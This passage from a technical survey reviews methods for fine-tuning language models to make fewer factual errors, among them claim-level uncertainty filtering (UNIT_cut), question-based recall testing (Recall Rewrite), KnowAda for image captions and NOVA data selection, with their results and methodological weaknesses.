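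Altinisik and colleagues propose a way to lose fewer correct answers. Their training examples show the model answering a question, answering a related question, answering the first one again and then judging whether its two answers to the first question agree. If the answers disagree, the example ends in a refusal. Because some of these intermediate answers are false, the researchers keep them in the text as context but exclude them from the training objective, so the model doesn't learn to reproduce them. After this training, Gemma-2 9B gave 74.3% correct and 9.7% wrong answers, a much smaller loss of correct answers than with knowledge probing.

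Training on the false answers as well did less harm than one might expect. Gemma-2 9B then gave 70.5% correct and 6.6% wrong answers, so it refused more often and made fewer errors. The other Gemma model and both Qwen models did the same, while the two Llama models made slightly more errors. However, these false answers came with a judgment that something was wrong, unlike the errors in FLAME's training data.

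### Lucky guesses

Evidence Rewrite and HALT accept a claim if the base model wrote it and the evidence supports it, but a model can write a true claim by chance. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that some correct answers are lucky guesses on a test made up mostly of obscure facts, where small models get only 5–10% right. A model that learns to refuse will therefore give fewer correct answers on this test even if it has forgotten nothing.

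A fact-check lets lucky guesses through, and it is least effective on the subjects where models hallucinate most. In an invented example, a base model writes 100 claims. It knows the facts behind 40 of them and states 95% of those correctly, and it guesses the other 60 and gets 10% right. The check passes 38 known claims and 6 guesses, so the share of guesses falls from 60% to 14%. If the subject is obscure and the model knows only 10 of the facts and guesses the other 90, about 9 known claims and 9 guesses pass, so about half of the claims in the training answer are still guesses.

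Choosing the most accurate of several answers makes the problem worse. If a model has a one-in-five chance of guessing someone's birth year, at least one of five answers will have the right year 67% of the time, and the lucky guess raises that answer's ranking. HALT's lower thresholds reduce this effect by avoiding the best answers. But HALT never requires a statement to appear in more than one of the five answers, and Evidence Rewrite checks only one answer.

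A lucky guess at least puts no false fact into the training data, but it still gives the model practice in guessing.

A model can answer a question correctly without guessing and still fail when the question is asked differently. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same factual and mathematical questions to 16 models in different wordings, formats, contexts and languages. One question about the television series *Zoey 101* got the right network, Nickelodeon, in its original form and the wrong one, MTV, in another language. The researchers also measured how much each model's internal representation of a question changed between versions. On questions that Qwen2.5 7B had first answered correctly, its later accuracy was 83.8% when the representation was more stable and 66.3% when it was less stable. Weak language skills could explain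 some of the failures, but one correct answer is limited evidence that a model knows something.

A single answer can also understate a model's knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), leading models failed to recall 26–34% of the tested facts when they answered directly, but only 11–12% when they could reason first.

Asking the model the same question several times helps with both errors. Llama 3 and Phi-4 were tested this way on short questions, and the method could also work for long answers if a developer kept only supported claims that recur across several samples. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) builds its refusal data from signals inside the model instead of from whether the model's answers are correct.

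### Subjects without written evidence

The checker in Evidence Rewrite has only two labels, so it treats claims that lack evidence the same as claims that the evidence contradicts. A base model may know a lot about a software library that has no Wikipedia page, but the pipeline would delete most of it. The evidence also comes from an April 2023 copy of Wikipedia, so true claims about later events are likely to fail. When Becker and colleagues test their finished models, they use a third label for claims that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes, and leave those claims out of the score. The pipeline therefore removes some claims from the training data that the test would not penalise.

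GPT-4o mini checks statements both when the training data is built and in the final test. If it tends to accept a certain kind of false or empty statement, a model trained with Evidence Rewrite will learn to make such statements and will get credit for them in the test. The human answers used in ordinary SFT were not selected by GPT-4o mini, so the comparison probably favours Evidence Rewrite a little.

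Even with good evidence, checkers make mistakes. HALT tested its checker, Llama-3 405B, against hand labels for 300 answers in each subject. The checker misjudged about 3% of the statements in biographies, 8% in medicine, 11% of the steps in mathematics and 15% of the lines of code. For reasoning tasks, HALT used only datasets with worked solutions, because the checker was much less accurate without them. Many everyday requests have neither a worked solution nor an encyclopedia article to check against.

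Meta's approach starts from a passage and asks only questions that the passage answers, so there is no need to search for evidence. The passage may be wrong, however, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* acknowledges that pre-training data are not always correct or consistent. Meta therefore added a small amount of labelled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

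## Removing unknown claims from human answers

Self-generated answers can leave out true facts that the model has learned. Other methods start from the human answer and delete only the claims outside the base model's knowledge. Every remaining claim comes from a person, so the model's errors enter the training data only where the human writer made the same errors.

UNIT_cut tests whether the model knows a claim using the probabilities the model gives to the claim's words. Recall Rewrite turns the claim into questions and checks whether the model can answer them.

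### Measuring familiarity with word probabilities

The simplest measure of familiarity is the probability the model assigns to the claim's words. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* why this can mislead. A model writing about an artist's education may divide probability among the kinds of fact it could give next, such as the year of graduation or the field of study. It may also divide it among words for the same field, such as "art" and "painting", or among different fields, such as painting, acting and sculpture. All of these lower the probability of the word "painting", but only the last is a sign that the model lacks this knowledge.

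Their measure, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), tries to isolate that last kind of uncertainty. For each word in the claim, it takes the model's most probable alternatives at that position. A second model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, compares the text ending in each alternative with the text ending in the original word. It gives the alternative one of three labels: entailing (the same meaning), contradicting (the same kind of fact with different content) or neutral (a different kind of fact). Then

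CCP(word) = P(entailing alternatives) / [P(entailing alternatives) + P(contradicting alternatives)],

where P is the total probability of the alternatives with that label. The original word counts as entailing, neutral alternatives drop out, and function words such as "the" automatically score 1. The uncertainty of a claim with n words is

U(claim) = 1 − CCP(word 1) × CCP(word 2) × … × CCP(word n).

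As an invented example, take the three-word claim "She won silver" in an athlete's biography.

| Word | Entailing | Contradicting | Neutral | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | – | – | – | 1 (function word) |
| won | won 0.50, earned 0.10 | lost 0.15 | was 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8 |
| silver | silver 0.30, second 0.06 | gold 0.24, bronze 0.12 | a 0.28 | 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.5 |

The product is 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the uncertainty is 0.6. If the model gave "She" a probability of 0.6, the plain probability of the three words would be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09, which makes the claim look much less familiar. Most of the difference comes from choices unrelated to the medal.

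Fadeeva and colleagues designed CCP to flag doubtful claims in a model's own output. In a biography of Madonna, it flagged a wrong number of awards, while plain probability flagged a correct claim instead. CCP also beat simpler measures on biographies from seven models in four languages.

### How UNIT_cut builds its training set

*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper that gave the glial cell example, applies CCP to human-written answers. Wu, Ni and colleagues chose CCP because a benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues (2025) had found it the best measure for single claims. Their method, UNIT_cut, has four steps.

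1. A language model sorts the instructions. Only those that purely ask for information go through the remaining steps.
2. A language model splits each human answer into claims, and the method calculates each claim's uncertainty from the base model's word probabilities.
3. Claims with an uncertainty above the 75th percentile for the dataset count as unknown.
4. GPT-4o receives the instruction and the remaining claims, in their original order, and joins them into a fluent answer without adding facts. If no claims remain, the answer becomes an apology. If all of them remain, the human answer stays as it was.

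A cutoff at the 75th percentile labels a quarter of the claims unknown whether the model knows nearly all of them or very few. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that CCP has no natural cutoff and that they chose this one for simplicity.

The resulting cutoffs are also very lenient. A claim counts as unknown only if its product of CCP values is below about 0.0025 in the LFRQA dataset or about 0.037 in the other dataset, LIMA. "She won silver", with a product of 0.4, would count as known in both. Products get this small partly because each extra word can only lower them. If each word scores 0.9, a three-word claim has a product of 0.73 and a ten-word claim has a product of 0.35. UNIT_cut may therefore remove some claims because they are long rather than unfamiliar.

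CCP also makes little sense for some kinds of writing. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that must calculate a = 2 + 2 and then b = a + 1. If it wrongly writes a = 3 and then b = 4, CCP may flag the first step but not the second, because 4 follows from 3. In a story, an improbable word may be a good choice. CCP also can't score facts in a table, such as the populations of German cities in one LIMA answer. Because of these limits, only 171 of LIMA's 1,022 examples qualify for rewriting.

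### What UNIT_cut gained and lost

LFRQA has 14,016 human answers to questions in seven subject areas, including finance, technology and biomedicine. Its answers average 8.6 claims, compared with 44 in LIMA. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B for three passes on 10%, 40%, 70% or all of LFRQA, with and without LIMA. They trained each model once on the original answers and once on the UNIT_cut version.

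The table shows the results with all of LFRQA. Each cell gives the score after ordinary SFT, followed by the change with UNIT_cut. Truthfulness is the percentage of claims that the automatic checker judged true, and informativeness is the win rate against a model trained on LIMA.

| Model and data | Truthfulness, biographies | Truthfulness, WildHalu | Informativeness, biographies | Informativeness, WildHalu |
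|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LFRQA | 50.2 (+20.4) | 73.8 (+15.1) | 15.6 (−5.6) | 18.8 (−8.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LFRQA and LIMA | 46.8 (+17.5) | 73.0 (+13.1) | 26.3 (−13.5) | 27.4 (−14.5) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, LFRQA | 49.6 (+4.9) | 80.6 (+2.5) | 47.5 (−7.8) | 39.9 (+5.3) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, LFRQA and LIMA | 44.6 (+5.3) | 79.8 (+3.2) | 36.3 (+8.4) | 44.9 (−5.9) |

Truthfulness rose in all 32 comparisons across both models, all eight data mixtures and both sets of prompts. The average gain on biographies was 14.6 points for Llama and 8.0 for Qwen. On WildHalu, it was 9.9 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen. Wu and colleagues report a p-value far below 0.001, but that overstates the certainty, since the training sets overlap and the comparisons are not independent.

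With Llama, the effect grew with the amount of data. As the share of LFRQA rose from 10% to 100%, the model's score on biographies fell from 56.5 to 50.2 with the original answers and rose from 59.7 to 70.5 with the edited ones. We would expect this if training on unfamiliar facts makes a model less truthful. Qwen, by contrast, became more truthful about biographies with more of the original LFRQA, and its gain from UNIT_cut shrank from 14.3 points to 4.9. Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker models find more of a dataset unfamiliar and so gain more from cutting. This could explain why Qwen gained less overall, but not why its scores improved with more unedited data.

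Llama became less informative in all 16 comparisons. GPT-4o ignored correctness when judging, so an answer could lose as much credit for dropping a false detail as a true one. The scores might therefore overstate the loss for a user who cares about accuracy.

Qwen became more informative in 11 of its 16 comparisons, which is surprising because the method only removes information. GPT-4o's writing may be part of the reason. If unknown claims were spread evenly over LFRQA, only about one answer in twelve would have none, so GPT-4o must have written most of the edited answers. Wu and colleagues prompted it to write helpful, natural prose with plenty of logical connectives. They report no control in which GPT-4o rewrote the answers but kept every claim, so the new style could explain some of the changes in both truthfulness and informativeness.

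### Keeping the claims and listing the doubtful ones

To avoid losing detail, Wu and colleagues also tried a version called UNIT_ref. It uses the same uncertainty scores but keeps the human answer intact and adds a "reflection" section at the end. This section lists the uncertain claims if there are between one and ten. If there are none, it contains a statement of confidence in the answer, and if there are more than ten, it contains a statement of doubt about most of the answer. After training, the model should write its answers in full and then list the claims it is unsure about.

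UNIT_ref still trains the model on the unfamiliar facts, so there is little reason to expect better answers. With the reflection section left out, neither truthfulness nor informativeness differed significantly from ordinary SFT, so any benefit has to come from the warnings.

Wu and colleagues tested the warnings with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of doubtful claims that the model lists and the share of other claims that it leaves off the list. Guessing gives 50%. When CCP scores determined which claims counted as doubtful, Llama trained on all of LFRQA scored 69% on biographies and 71% on WildHalu, so it had learned to predict its own uncertainty scores fairly well. When false claims counted as doubtful instead, it scored only 54% and 51%. A false claim was about 8 percentage points more likely than a true one to appear on the list for biographies, and about 2 points more likely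 for WildHalu. A user who checked only the listed claims would miss most of the false claims that this method is supposed to catch.

Better training could improve this only by a limited amount. Wu and colleagues calculated the CCP of every claim in the finished answers and searched for the cutoff that best separated true claims from false ones. For the same model, the best possible scores were 64% and 61%, so CCP misses many of the model's confident errors. It could still work better as a filter for training data, because there it has to separate familiar facts from unfamiliar ones, and most of the facts in human answers are presumably true.

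### Asking the model about each claim

Becker and colleagues object that the CCP test depends on a claim's wording and position, and that it covers only what the answer states, not the background knowledge needed to write it. Their own method, Recall Rewrite, replaces the test with questions that the base model answers. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, does every other step.

1. GPT-5 mini lists the claims behind a human answer. Its prompt describes a curriculum designer who must teach a student everything needed to reproduce the answer, so the list includes unstated background, methods and conventions.
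2. It separates the claims that depend on knowledge from those that rest on opinion, context or general reasoning. The second group always stays.
3. For each knowledge-dependent claim, it writes five questions that should not give the answer away.
4. The base model answers each question twice, with a few unrelated questions and answers in its prompt as examples.
5. GPT-5 mini labels each of the ten answers as entailing the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it.
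6. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get an entailing answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.
7. GPT-5 mini edits the unknown claims out of the human answer, with the smallest changes it can make. If too little remains, it substitutes a fixed sentence declining to answer.

In symbols, let eⱼ and dⱼ be the numbers of entailing and contradicting answers to question j. A claim is known if

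|{j : eⱼ ≥ 1}| ≥ 2 and |{j : dⱼ ≥ 1}| ≤ 2.

A question can count toward both totals if its two answers disagree. Requiring two entailing questions guards against a question whose wording gives the answer away, and permitting two contradicting ones allows for vague questions with several right answers.

In the final step, GPT-5 mini edits the original answer in place, while UNIT_cut's rewriter writes a new answer from only a list of claims. The median answer that did not become a refusal kept 97% of its characters, so a change in writing style is less likely to explain any gain.

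### Some claims that passed and failed

The table shows what happened to six claims when Becker and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-4B.

| Claim | Entailing answers | Contradicting | Unrelated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe | 0 | 10 | 0 | Removed |
| An adult groundhog eats up to a pound of vegetation a day | 0 | 10 | 0 | Removed |
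| Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596 | 7 | 3 | 0 | Removed |
| The capital of Poland-Lithuania moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596 | 4 | 0 | 6 | Kept |
| A large language model learns to process and generate human language | 2 | 0 | 8 | Removed |
| ChatGPT can translate between languages | 10 | 0 | 0 | Kept |

The dark matter claim comes from a two-sentence human answer. The first sentence describes dark matter as a hypothetical form of matter that does not interact with the electromagnetic field, and the second gives the 85% figure. All ten of the model's answers gave 27%, so the claim failed both conditions: none of the five questions got an entailing answer, and all five got contradicting ones. GPT-5 mini deleted the second sentence and left the first unchanged. The other seven knowledge-dependent claims passed, with at least eight entailing answers each.

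The model was close to knowing the deleted claim. One of its answers added that ordinary matter makes up about 5%. This figure and the 27% for dark matter are both shares of the universe's total mass and energy, so dark matter makes up 27 / (27 + 5), or about 84%, of all matter. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* attributes more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors on factual questions to facts that the model has stored but fails to recall. Recall Rewrite treats such facts as unknown, which is reasonable for its purpose because the training answer would have the model state 85% without first working it out.

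CCP could also misjudge the same claim because of word order. In the human answer, the number comes before the words "of the matter", so the text before it doesn't show whether it is a share of matter or of all mass and energy. Even a model that had learned both figures would give some probability to 27, and CCP would count this as a contradiction. The score would change if the number came at the end of the sentence.

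The groundhog claim comes from an answer to the tongue twister about how much wood a woodchuck would chuck. In the human answer, a woodchuck would chuck as much wood as it eats in vegetation, which is one pound. The edited version replaces the amounts of both vegetation and wood with "a modest amount". It still makes sense, but it trains the model to be vague when it doesn't know a figure.

### How strict the recall test is

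The rule penalizes wrong answers much more than vague ones. Suppose each of the ten answers has the same, independent chance of being right. The table shows how often a claim would pass if every miss contradicted it, and how often if every miss were unrelated to it.

| Chance that an answer is right | Claim passes if misses contradict it | Claim passes if misses are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.06% | 59% |
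| 50% | 10% | 98% |
| 70% | 48% | over 99% |
| 90% | 95% | over 99% |

In the middle column, at least three of the five questions must have two right answers each. Guesses that are right one time in five almost never meet this requirement, so Recall Rewrite is good at excluding lucky guesses about facts like birth years, where a wrong guess names a different year. It is less strict when the model tends to miss by being vague. Real answers to the same question aren't independent, so the true rates will differ, but the contrast should remain.

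Most claims pass. Becker and colleagues ran the method on 3,467 English examples from Open Assistant, which FLAME also used, and repeated it for a second base model, OLMo 3 7B.

| | Qwen3-4B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in total | 64,301 | 64,301 |
| Knowledge-dependent claims | 39,853 | 39,853 |
| Removed as unknown | 8,199 (20.6%) | 7,685 (19.3%) |
| Entailing answers | 62.5% | 70.6% |
| Contradicting answers | 12.4% | 14.1% |
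| Unrelated answers | 25.1% | 15.3% |
| Training answers replaced by refusals | 302 | 292 |

The 20.6% is close to UNIT_cut's 25%, but UNIT_cut fixes its share in advance, while the 20.6% depends on the model and dataset. Fewer claims would be removed for a model that knew more. Claims that don't depend on knowledge are always kept, so 87% of all claims remained for Qwen3-4B, and 1,127 answers had none removed.

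GPT-5 mini cost $43.98 for 3,468 examples (one was later dropped because of a formatting error), or about 1.3 cents each. This included $27.64 for writing the questions and $10.92 for labelling the answers. The base model also had to write about 400,000 short answers. At the same rates, a dataset of a million examples would cost about $12,700 and need more than 100 million answers. Becker and colleagues see the method more as a precise diagnostic tool than as a complete recipe for large datasets, which would need a cheaper test. CCP does not require sampled answers.

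### Where Recall Rewrite goes wrong

Becker and colleagues reviewed the edited data and published its failures as well as its successes. Many of the failures began with poorly targeted questions. In the human answer about Poland, one claim is that Warsaw was the capital in 1640 and another is that it became the capital in 1596. A separate claim covers the city, so the second claim adds only the year, which nine of the ten answers gave correctly. But all five questions also asked for the city, and three of the answers named Lwów, Kraków or Lublin. The claim failed because three questions had contradicting answers and the rule allows only two. The nearly identical claim about the move from Kraków passed because some of its questions mentioned Kraków, which made Warsaw easier to recall.

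The prompt for writing questions causes this problem because it requires each question to cover every part of a claim, so an error on one part causes the rest to be removed too. Of the 8,199 removed claims, 392 (4.8%) had at least six entailing answers out of ten.

Another 1,575 removed claims (19.2%) had no contradicting answers and failed only because too few answers matched. The claim about large language models is one of these. When asked what kind of AI model handles human language, the model mostly answered "language model" or "natural language processing model". GPT-5 mini labelled these answers as unrelated because they left out the word "large". The model may really not know some of the 1,575 claims, but in cases like this one the test measures how strictly GPT-5 mini judges the answers.

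The editing step can also cut too much. When GPT-5 mini removed that general claim from an answer about ChatGPT, it also deleted the sentence on what ChatGPT can do, although every claim in that sentence had passed. In another example, a user typed the opening words of Haddaway's song "What Is Love", and the person answering asked whether the user wanted to know more about it. The edited answer still contains an offer to say more about "the song", but without naming one. In an answer about the programming language Rust, the method removed a claim about one of the language's constructs, and GPT-5 mini rewrote the working code to avoid that construct.

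Needless refusals are probably the most harmful failure, since each one trains the model to decline a request it could have answered. Of the 302 refusals in Qwen3-4B's training data, 114 replaced answers that had lost at most a quarter of their knowledge-dependent claims, and 7 replaced answers that had lost none. One of those seven was for a logic puzzle that asks whether the user has eaten any pizza today, given that all pizzas are food and the user has eaten no food today. The human answer correctly says no, and every claim behind it passed, but GPT-5 mini judged the information insufficient to answer.

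About 18% of the answers containing code became refusals, compared with 7% of the others. One request was for a Python program that generates Tribonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous three. Of the 16 knowledge-dependent claims in the answer, only one failed, a minor point about whether the sequence's index is always a non-negative integer. The model's answers disagreed because people number the sequence in different ways. Nothing in the code depended on this claim, but a refusal replaced the whole program.

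The refused requests also include one for a funny joke and one for a drawing of a cat made from text characters, and training makes the model more likely to refuse creative requests. Becker and colleagues suggest allowing a refusal only when at least one claim has been removed. That would fix only the 7 clearest cases. The other 107 would need a stricter rule, such as allowing a refusal only when most of the knowledge-dependent claims have failed. FLAME and UNIT_cut avoid some of these refusals by leaving alone any instructions that don't ask for facts, whereas Recall Rewrite processes every example.

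### The same idea for image captions

Before either of these methods, *Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to vision-language models, which take an image and text as input. Developers train these models on long, detailed captions, and a small model may be unable to see everything a caption describes. The model is limited mostly by what it can see rather than by the facts it has stored, but the training problem is similar.

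The KnowAda method uses Google's Gemini models to write about 13 questions for each caption. The model to be fine-tuned answers each question ten times using the image, and Gemini grades the answers. A question counts as unknown if its difficulty, the share of wrong answers, is above a chosen threshold. Gemini then removes the details covered by the unknown questions from the caption.

One caption describes a monorail in Las Vegas with three limousines parked beneath it. The model identified the monorail in six of ten answers, for a difficulty of 0.4, and counted the limousines correctly in four, for a difficulty of 0.6. With a threshold of 50%, the monorail stays and "three limousines" becomes "vehicles". The main experiments used a stricter threshold of 20%, at which both details count as unknown.

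Yanuka and colleagues tested three small models on DOCCI, a set of captions written by people. They also tested one of the models on PixelProse, a larger set of machine-written captions. Each cell in the table gives the result with the original captions, then with the edited ones. An automatic checker compared the models' captions with reference captions.

| Model and captions | Claims that contradict the reference (%) | Reference details covered (%) | Words per caption |
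|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, DOCCI | 41.6, 38.3 | 24.6, 28.7 | 62, 65 |
| TinyLLaVA, DOCCI | 53.0, 42.6 | 22.4, 19.1 | 100, 53 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DOCCI | 47.2, 33.7 | 33.7, 25.8 | 109, 55 |
| PaliGemma, PixelProse | 44.1, 35.0 | 38.4, 38.2 | 70, 48 |

The error rate fell in every row. When people checked the LLaVA captions against the images, the share of wrong claims also fell, from 33.4% to 17.1%, though they checked only 20 images. Two of the models lost some correct detail on DOCCI, while PaliGemma lost almost none on PixelProse.

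The three largest reductions in errors came with much shorter captions and may have been due to brevity alone. Yanuka and colleagues found that errors become more common toward the end of a caption, so a model that stops sooner will make fewer. They tested this explanation with a version of KnowAda that removed details at random. LLaVA's contradiction rate was 47.2% with the original captions, 34.7% with random removal and 33.7% with targeted removal, so random removal achieved 12.5 of the 13.5 points of improvement. Targeted removal preserved slightly more correct detail, covering 25.8% of the reference compared with 23.9% for random removal.

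The control is weak evidence for Yanuka and colleagues' claim that unknown details cause hallucinations, because the difference between the two versions is small and comes from a single model. PaliGemma's result on DOCCI is better evidence that targeting matters, since errors fell by 3.3 points even though the captions became slightly longer. How the details are removed also seems to matter, because deleting whole sentences or asking Gemini to simplify the captions worked less well than KnowAda. Wu and colleagues ran no control with random removal, so shorter answers could explain part of UNIT_cut's gain too.

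Only about half of the unknown questions in DOCCI were common to all three models, so a developer who switches to a new base model has to test it and edit the captions again, as with UNIT_cut and Recall Rewrite.

With images, a developer can also edit the image to match the description. *DreamRealm* (2026) starts from a model's own hallucinated description of an image and edits the image just enough to make the description true. The model then trains on the matching pairs, with an added contrastive objective that teaches it which description belongs to which image. This keeps the detail that KnowAda would delete, but it can't be used for claims about the real world, because a developer can't change the facts to match them.

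## Discarding whole examples the model does not know

Dropping a whole example is simpler than editing its answer. Editing requires one model to find the answer's claims and another to write up the claims that are kept, and both make mistakes. Dropping examples leaves the remaining answers in their original wording and style, but it also shrinks the dataset, which can change the model's accuracy regardless of which facts were removed.

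Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, rank every example by how familiar it looks to the base model and train on the top few percent. They tested their method, NOVA, mainly on Llama-3-8B with Alpaca, a set of 52,002 demonstrations whose answers came from an OpenAI model.

### How NOVA scores an example

1. The base model writes ten answers to the instruction, with a few worked examples in its prompt.
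2. NOVA reads the model's internal representation of each answer, a list of several thousand numbers taken from the last layer at the answer's last token. It measures how far apart the ten lists are. A small spread suggests that the model has one settled answer.
3. A small model of the kind that CCP uses compares the ten answers in pairs. If each answer follows from the other, the two go into the same group.
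4. The same model compares the dataset's answer with each of the ten. The dataset's answer joins the group in which it matches the largest fraction of members.
5. NOVA combines the spread and the size of that group into a familiarity score, and ranks all the examples by it.
6. A separate model ranks the examples by quality. It learned from 3,751 Alpaca examples that language experts had revised, with the amount of revision as a sign of poor quality. NOVA averages the two ranks and keeps the best 5%, 10% or 15%.

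For an instruction q, the spread is the differential entropy of a normal distribution fitted to the ten representations:

F_ins(q) = ½ (log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λ_d) + G.

Here d is the length of each list, the λs are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix (the variances along its main directions), and G = (d/2)(log 2π + 1) is a constant. For the dataset's answer r, the match is the share of the K = 10 answers in the group it joins:

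F_res(r) = k_target / K.

The familiarity score is F_res(r) / F_ins(q).

Suppose the ten answers form groups of six, three and one, and the dataset's answer matches five of the six and one of the three. It joins the group of six, so F_res is 0.6. If it also matched the single answer, it would join that group instead, having matched one out of one, and F_res would drop to 0.1.

The paper prints two of these formulas differently. It swaps the arguments in the ratio, giving F_res(q) / F_ins(r), which is a harmless slip. More seriously, its entropy formula adds up the eigenvalues without taking their logarithms. Ten points vary in at most nine directions, so nearly all of the 4,096 eigenvalues for Llama-3-8B are zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A program using the correct formula must therefore first add a small number to each eigenvalue. Even then, F_ins can be negative, in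 which case a better match would lower the familiarity score.

The printed sum avoids both problems, because it is half the total variance plus G. It also fits the paper's statement that F_ins approaches G for a familiar instruction. But G is about 5,800 here, so the spread might hardly affect the ratio. Anyone rebuilding NOVA from the paper has to choose between these versions, and the choice could change which examples NOVA selects.

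### Results on Alpaca

Si and colleagues compared NOVA with three selection methods that don't test familiarity. IFD selects instructions that are hard to follow, CaR selects for quality and variety, and Nuggets selects examples that help with other tasks when placed in the prompt. The LongFact benchmark contains prompts for long descriptions of objects and concepts. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers to 80 varied requests.

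| Training data | FActScore, biographies | Claims per biography | Supported claims, LongFact (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 42.4 | 17.1 | 83.1 | 51.9 |
| IFD, best 5% | 48.1 | 21.0 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| CaR, best 5% | 47.9 | 16.2 | 82.9 | 56.6 |
| Nuggets, best 5% | 48.2 | 18.3 | 84.9 | 60.0 |
| NOVA, best 5% | 50.3 | 17.9 | 87.6 | 60.5 |

NOVA raised the biography score by 7.9 points. Every model answered every biography request, so refusals did not inflate the scores. NOVA's biographies were no shorter than those of the model trained on all the data, and they averaged roughly nine supported claims instead of seven, with about one fewer unsupported claim. NOVA also scored higher than FLAME's preference stage, which reached 47.2 after SFT on all of Alpaca.

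The gain in following instructions has little to do with familiarity, since IFD and Nuggets produced almost the same gain. Alpaca-GPT4 has the same instructions with better answers, written by GPT-4. On that dataset, NOVA scored 64.6 on MT-Bench, about the same as training on the full dataset (64.3) and slightly below the other selectors (65.0 to 66.2).

*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) got mixed results when it used NOVA as a baseline for its own training method, on real user requests with answers from DeepSeek-V3. Compared with ordinary SFT, NOVA raised the average on three factual tests from 74.0 to 74.4 for Qwen3-4B and from 73.0 to 74.9 for Qwen3-8B, but lowered it from 71.5 to 67.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. These tests put source text in the prompt, so they mostly measure how well a model uses a passage rather than its stored knowledge. *PRISM* also replaced NOVA's quality model with a different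 one.

### Familiarity or a smaller dataset

All the models made three passes through their data, so a model trained on 5% of Alpaca (about 2,600 examples) took about 490 training steps, while one trained on the full dataset took about 9,750. The other selectors give a rough idea of how much this difference matters.

| Share of Alpaca used | Average FActScore of the other selectors | Their gain over all of Alpaca | NOVA's FActScore | NOVA's lead over them |
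|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48.1 | 5.7 | 50.3 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 44.7 | 2.3 | 46.8 | 2.1 |
| 15% | 43.5 | 1.1 | 45.9 | 2.4 |

By this comparison, selectors that ignore familiarity achieved 5.7 of the 7.9 points (72%), so the familiarity test accounts for about 28% of the gain. NOVA's lead stays near two points at each subset size, while the rest of the gain shrinks as the subset grows. The share also varies by model. By the same calculation with the 5% subset, familiarity accounts for about 41% of the gain for Qwen-2 and 78% for the original LLaMA. It also accounts for most of the gain on LongFact, where NOVA gained 4.5 points and the other selectors averaged less than one.

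Si and colleagues removed one part of NOVA at a time, keeping 5% of the Alpaca-GPT4 examples in each test. The results suggest that familiarity plays a larger role.

| How the examples were ranked | FActScore, biographies | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking, all the data | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Quality only | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Familiarity only | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Both (NOVA) | 50.5 | 64.6 |

Adding familiarity to the quality rank raised the score by 6.8 points, or 79% of NOVA's total gain on this dataset. Familiarity's share would be only 41% if the comparison were instead with the three outside selectors, which averaged 46.9. Another test also counts against dataset size as the main cause. When Si and colleagues turned off the randomness in sampling, the ten answers became identical, so their spread gave no information, and NOVA's score with 5% of the data fell to 43.6.

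The two estimates differ because each selector also changes the kind of training data. The quality rank may favour detailed answers with many unfamiliar facts, which would hide some of the benefit of a smaller dataset. A random 5% would be a much better baseline, but Si and colleagues don't include one. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares its selector with random subsets of Alpaca, but it measures general answer quality instead of factual accuracy.

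Familiarity alone gave a high score of 55.6, but MT-Bench fell by almost 16 points. The most familiar example in Alpaca is a request for the opposite of "assured", answered only with "Doubtful". A model trained on many such examples may write very short biographies, which tend to contain fewer errors. Si and colleagues give no claim counts for this version.

### Experiments that hold the size fixed

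Studies of short questions have the controls that NOVA lacks. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, ranked training questions by the popularity of their subjects on Wikipedia and trained models on the most popular half, the least popular half, a random half or the whole set. The most popular half matched or beat the whole set, the random half did only slightly worse, and the least popular half did clearly worst. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024), using 2,500 examples of each kind, also found that training on known facts gave the best results, followed by mixed facts and then unknown facts.

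In a stricter test, Ghosal and colleagues trained models only on questions whose answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor", so that the popular and obscure training sets had the same answers. They then tested the models on questions with other answers. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones.

Ghosal and colleagues think the model learns a shortcut. If it knows little about Edwin Wallock, the easiest way to learn the answer "actor" is to ignore the name and give a common occupation. They proved that this can happen in a very small network. In that network, training on a poorly stored fact shifts attention from the name to the type of question, and the shift affects every name in the same way. Training on a well-stored fact does the opposite, which may be why training on a random half of the examples, which includes some popular subjects,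 works nearly as well as training on the popular half.

The effect of familiarity also depends on dataset size. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, sorted questions about places by how often Llama-3-8B could already complete the fact. In each run, they trained the model for one pass over 240 or 1,920 examples from a single group.

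| How often the base model got the training facts right | Test accuracy after 240 examples (%) | Test accuracy after 1,920 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
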